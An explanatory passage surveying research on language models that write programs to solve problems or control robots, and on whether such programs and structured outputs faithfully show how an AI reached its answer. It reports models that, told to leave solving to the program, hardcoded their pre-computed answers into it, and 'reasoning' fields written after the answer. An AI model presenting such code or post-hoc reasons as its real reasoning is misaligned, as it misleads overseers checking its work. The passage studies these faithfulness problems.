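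Both teams also tested having the model write the program and then work out the result itself, instead of having a computer run the program. This lowered Gao and colleagues' score from 72.0 to 23.2 per cent and Lyu and colleagues' from 72.3 to 21.5. Codex scored about 20 per cent when it answered directly, so writing a program helped little unless a computer ran it. Newer models are much better at calculation, so a solver probably helps less on such problems now.

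### What running the program does not explain

One of the examples in *PAL* asks how many vegetables someone has, given a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program looks like this:

```
vegetables = {'potato': 2, 'cauliflower': 1, 'lettuce head': 1,
              'cabbage': 1, 'onion': 2}
answer = sum(vegetables.values())
```

Python only does the addition, after the language model has classified each item as a vegetable or not. If the list had included a tomato, the program would show whether the model counted it, but not why.

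Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers the problem-solving stage, but the translation stage "is still opaque". Similarly, *Logic-LM* (2023) translates questions for logic solvers and guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. That condition seems unnecessary, since a solver follows a mistranslated problem just as exactly as a correct one. The program would still show how the system got its answer, though to a different question.

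Readers often rely on comments and variable names, which the computer ignores. A variable called `money_left` could contain the money spent, and the program would still run. But names influence the model that writes the code. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in their examples with meaningless letters and left out comments, accuracy fell from 71.8 to 59.0 per cent, lower than with chain of thought. Adding comments raised it to 69.0 per cent.

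The comments in a program do not always match its code. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the comments state which earlier subquestions each step depends on, so software can check whether the code uses those results and no others. They estimate that 1.0 to 8.9 per cent of outputs, depending on the dataset, broke at least one of their consistency rules. Rejecting inconsistent outputs usually lowered accuracy, which suggests that many programs gave the right answer despite an inaccurate comment.

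### Whether people can check the code

Lyu and colleagues also asked people with programming experience to check programs that had produced correct answers. The reviewers judged about 90 per cent or more of the programs fully correct for most types of question, but 67 per cent for general knowledge. One program gave the right answer to a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great even though it contained the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The answer had to be yes or no, so a model could easily be right by luck.

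The reviewers made mistakes too. The researchers rechecked the date programs that reviewers had marked wrong and found that about 42 per cent were correct. Some reviewers wrongly believed that the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to answer the question. All the rejected programs about family relationships were sound, and reviewers had rejected them because the questions were ambiguous. The study doesn't show how well people would find errors in an agent's code at work, because the reviewers checked only short programs and didn't know how often a program with a correct answer is wrong.

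There is little other evidence about readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a readable program, learned from rewards, that decides which job a factory should do next, but it leaves studies with people to future work. A language model explains the program in ordinary language, and the paper suggests checking automatically that the explanation mentions only quantities that appear in the program and is right about whether each one counts for or against a choice. Such a check could also catch some misleading comments in programs that language models write.

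### Robot programs with functions to fill in later

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used language models to write programs that control robots. The prompt has two parts. A few lines of code list the functions that the robot provides, such as one that finds an object's position and one that puts one object on another. After these come example instructions, each with the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction goes at the end, and the model writes the code for it. For an instruction to stack the blocks in the empty bowl, the program is roughly:

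```
bowl   = parse_obj('empty bowl')
blocks = parse_obj('blocks')
stack_in_order([bowl] + blocks)
```

The first two lines match the descriptions to objects that the robot has detected. The function in the last line doesn't exist yet. The system finds any function without a definition and has the language model write it:

```
def stack_in_order(names):
    for i in range(len(names) - 1):
        put_first_on_second(names[i + 1], names[i])
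```

If the new function calls others that don't exist, the system repeats the process. The first draft is therefore a program sketch, and the model, rather than a search procedure, fills its holes. On 37 robot-programming problems, code that the largest Codex model wrote this way passed the tests 95 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when it wrote everything at once.

The model fills a hole in this sketch using only the function's name and inputs. Unlike the sketches in the previous section, this one has no assertion or score for checking whether the hole was filled correctly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

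They tested the programs on a simulated robot arm with coloured blocks and bowls. The table compares the programs' success rates with those of a language model that planned in English and CLIPort, a neural policy that learned from 30,000 demonstrations. "New details" means objects or places that were not in the examples or training data.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plan in English | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
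| Several steps, familiar | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, new details | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Several steps, new details and instructions | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Exact positions, familiar | 97.3% | not tested | 89.3% |
| Exact positions, new details | 0% | not tested | 73.3% |
| Exact positions, new details and instructions | about 0% | not tested | 62.0% |

The neural policy did better than the programs only at precise object placement in tasks it was trained on. The programs did much better on anything new, though they also had the advantage of existing functions that handled perception and movement.

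The program doesn't explain what happens inside those functions. A neural network detects the objects, and the program doesn't show why the network identified a shape as a bowl. Liang and colleagues suggest that CLIPort itself could implement `put_first_on_second`. A reader would then know what the robot was going to do but not how, as with the maze robot's learned skills.

A robot can also give a reason that its program did not compute. In one example, the robot moves until its detector reports a banana. When the user asks why it stopped, the language model writes a command that makes the robot say, "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The sentence is fixed text, so the robot would say it even if the detector had mistaken a yellow sponge for a banana.

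### Newer robot programs

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much such programs depend on functions that people design. It tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. At first the models could use powerful functions made for the job. The researchers then replaced these with basic ones, so the models had to combine separate tools for finding the object in the image, choosing a grip and calculating the arm's joint angles.

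Success rates fell as the researchers removed the ready-made functions. When the models had only basic functions and no examples, none matched the 88.5 per cent success rate of programs written by human experts. The comparison favours the experts, who could test and correct their programs while the models had one attempt. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old.

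Most of the models did better when they could see error messages and revise their code. Adding camera images made the results worse, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene improved them. Given this kind of feedback and examples of how to use the basic functions, models could do as well with those functions as with the ready-made ones. Fu and colleagues combined these methods in an agent that needed no training data for the tasks. They report that it matches, and sometimes beats, trained vision-language-action models, the same type of policy as the driving models described earlier.

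Both changes make the policy harder to read. A program that uses basic functions shows more of what the robot does, but it is longer. If an agent rewrites its code after each attempt, a supervisor who approves the first program has not seen the later versions.

Language models are also poor at choosing numbers for a controller. When a user told Liang and colleagues' robot to move faster, the model doubled its speed from 0.1 to 0.2, which was a reasonable guess, but keeping a machine stable takes more precision. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), the language model writes the program and a numerical search sets its constants. The model's program is again a sketch, much like the racing-car controller with three constants to fill in.

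### Solving the problem before writing the program

Today's language models often reason at length before they write any code, so a model can work out the answer first and then put it in the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling, logic and planning problems. One of their small examples is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Here are two programs that would print the same correct answer:

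```
# searches for an answer
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break

# prints an answer the model has already found
print(1, 2, 3)
```

Both programs are faithful in the narrow sense that running them produces the answer. The second does not explain the decision, because the model made it before writing the code.

The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but in 85 per cent of attempts they did at least some of it in their reasoning. Usually this only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer from scratch. But in 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9 per cent), the model had written some or all of the answer into the program. The table shows how often each kind of program was right when the answer in the model's reasoning was wrong.

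| What the program does | Programs | Correct when the model's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the model's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Searches, with some decisions already fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in an order that favours the model's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

When the model's own answer was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93 per cent of the time, so checking the output would not reveal which programs had searched. A reader of the code could easily spot a bare `print` statement, but would find it much harder to notice that a scheduling program visits people in an order the model chose beforehand.

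Amonkar and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning and the programs. That model agreed with the reference labels in 90 to 98 per cent of cases, but the samples were small. Most of the programs that simply printed an answer came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one set of problems. The finding that models solve problems in their reasoning is much more general than the finding that they copy the answer into the program.

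Warning the models not to do this reduced it by only about a quarter. Hiding the details of the problem worked far better. In a scheduling problem, the researchers replaced names and times with labels such as `Person1` and `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The models then did 97 per cent less solving in their reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. A model that isn't given the times has to write a program that works for any times, so readers can learn from the program how the system will handle other cases. The researchers tried this on only two kinds of scheduling problem, where the details are easy to separate from the structure.

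The models' own answers were wrong in only 2 to 13 per cent of the cases the researchers could check. Models this good at solving problems directly have less accuracy to gain from a solver than Codex did, and the main benefit of using one may be that people can check the program.

### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

Developers often require an agent to put its output in a fixed format even when it isn't writing a program. The most common is JSON, which uses labelled fields:

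```
{"reasoning": "40 × $10 + 5 × $12 = $460", "answer": 460}
```

Agents usually call tools in a structured format such as JSON, and developers could also use one to record an agent's reasons. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that requiring such a format can make a model less accurate. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote freely, but 87.0 per cent in a mode that guarantees valid JSON. Format requirements did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the model had to pick from a list of categories, such as possible diagnoses. The researchers suspect that restricting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

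Part of the loss arose because GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave its answer before its reason on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. The reason was therefore a post-hoc explanation that could not have helped the model reach the answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that Kurt disputes the original finding, attributing it to the prompt design and the way software extracted the answers. The data give this objection some support. Claude 3 Haiku scored only 23 per cent on the mathematics problems when it had to use specified JSON fields, but 60 per cent of its JSON outputs for those problems contained errors that stopped software from reading them. Tam and colleagues reply that other models lost accuracy with almost no such errors.

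*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates two possible causes. The first is asking for a format in the prompt, which gives the model a second task. The second is enforcing the format with software that blocks any word or symbol that would break the format's rules. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on science, mathematics and logic questions for seven of the paper's ten models, with their separate reasoning mode switched off.

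| Model | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, and most of the loss came from simply asking them to use a format. The three newest commercial models lost no accuracy when they were only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy dropped sharply when the format was enforced, because of formats other than JSON. The loss is evidently avoidable, since some models can use a format without losing accuracy.

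*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes most of the loss to enforcement. In its tests of three models, requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions drawn from them. Lee and colleagues also found only a small extra loss from enforcement for Qwen3-8B, about 2 points, and the conclusion of *Inference for Reasoning Models* depends heavily on the Llama result, so a developer would have to test the particular model.

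Output formats reduce accuracy most when they leave no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), JSON mode had no significant effect on GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems. But when the model had to reply with a function call, it wrote no reasoning first and solved only 10 per cent of them. An agent that has to issue a command immediately may have the same difficulty.

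Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason first, or by having it answer freely and then copy the answer into the format. The second method has a drawback if the format is also supposed to explain the decision, because the model fills in the "reasoning" field after it has answered. Anyone who reads only that field sees a rewritten version of the reasoning, which may omit or change something important.
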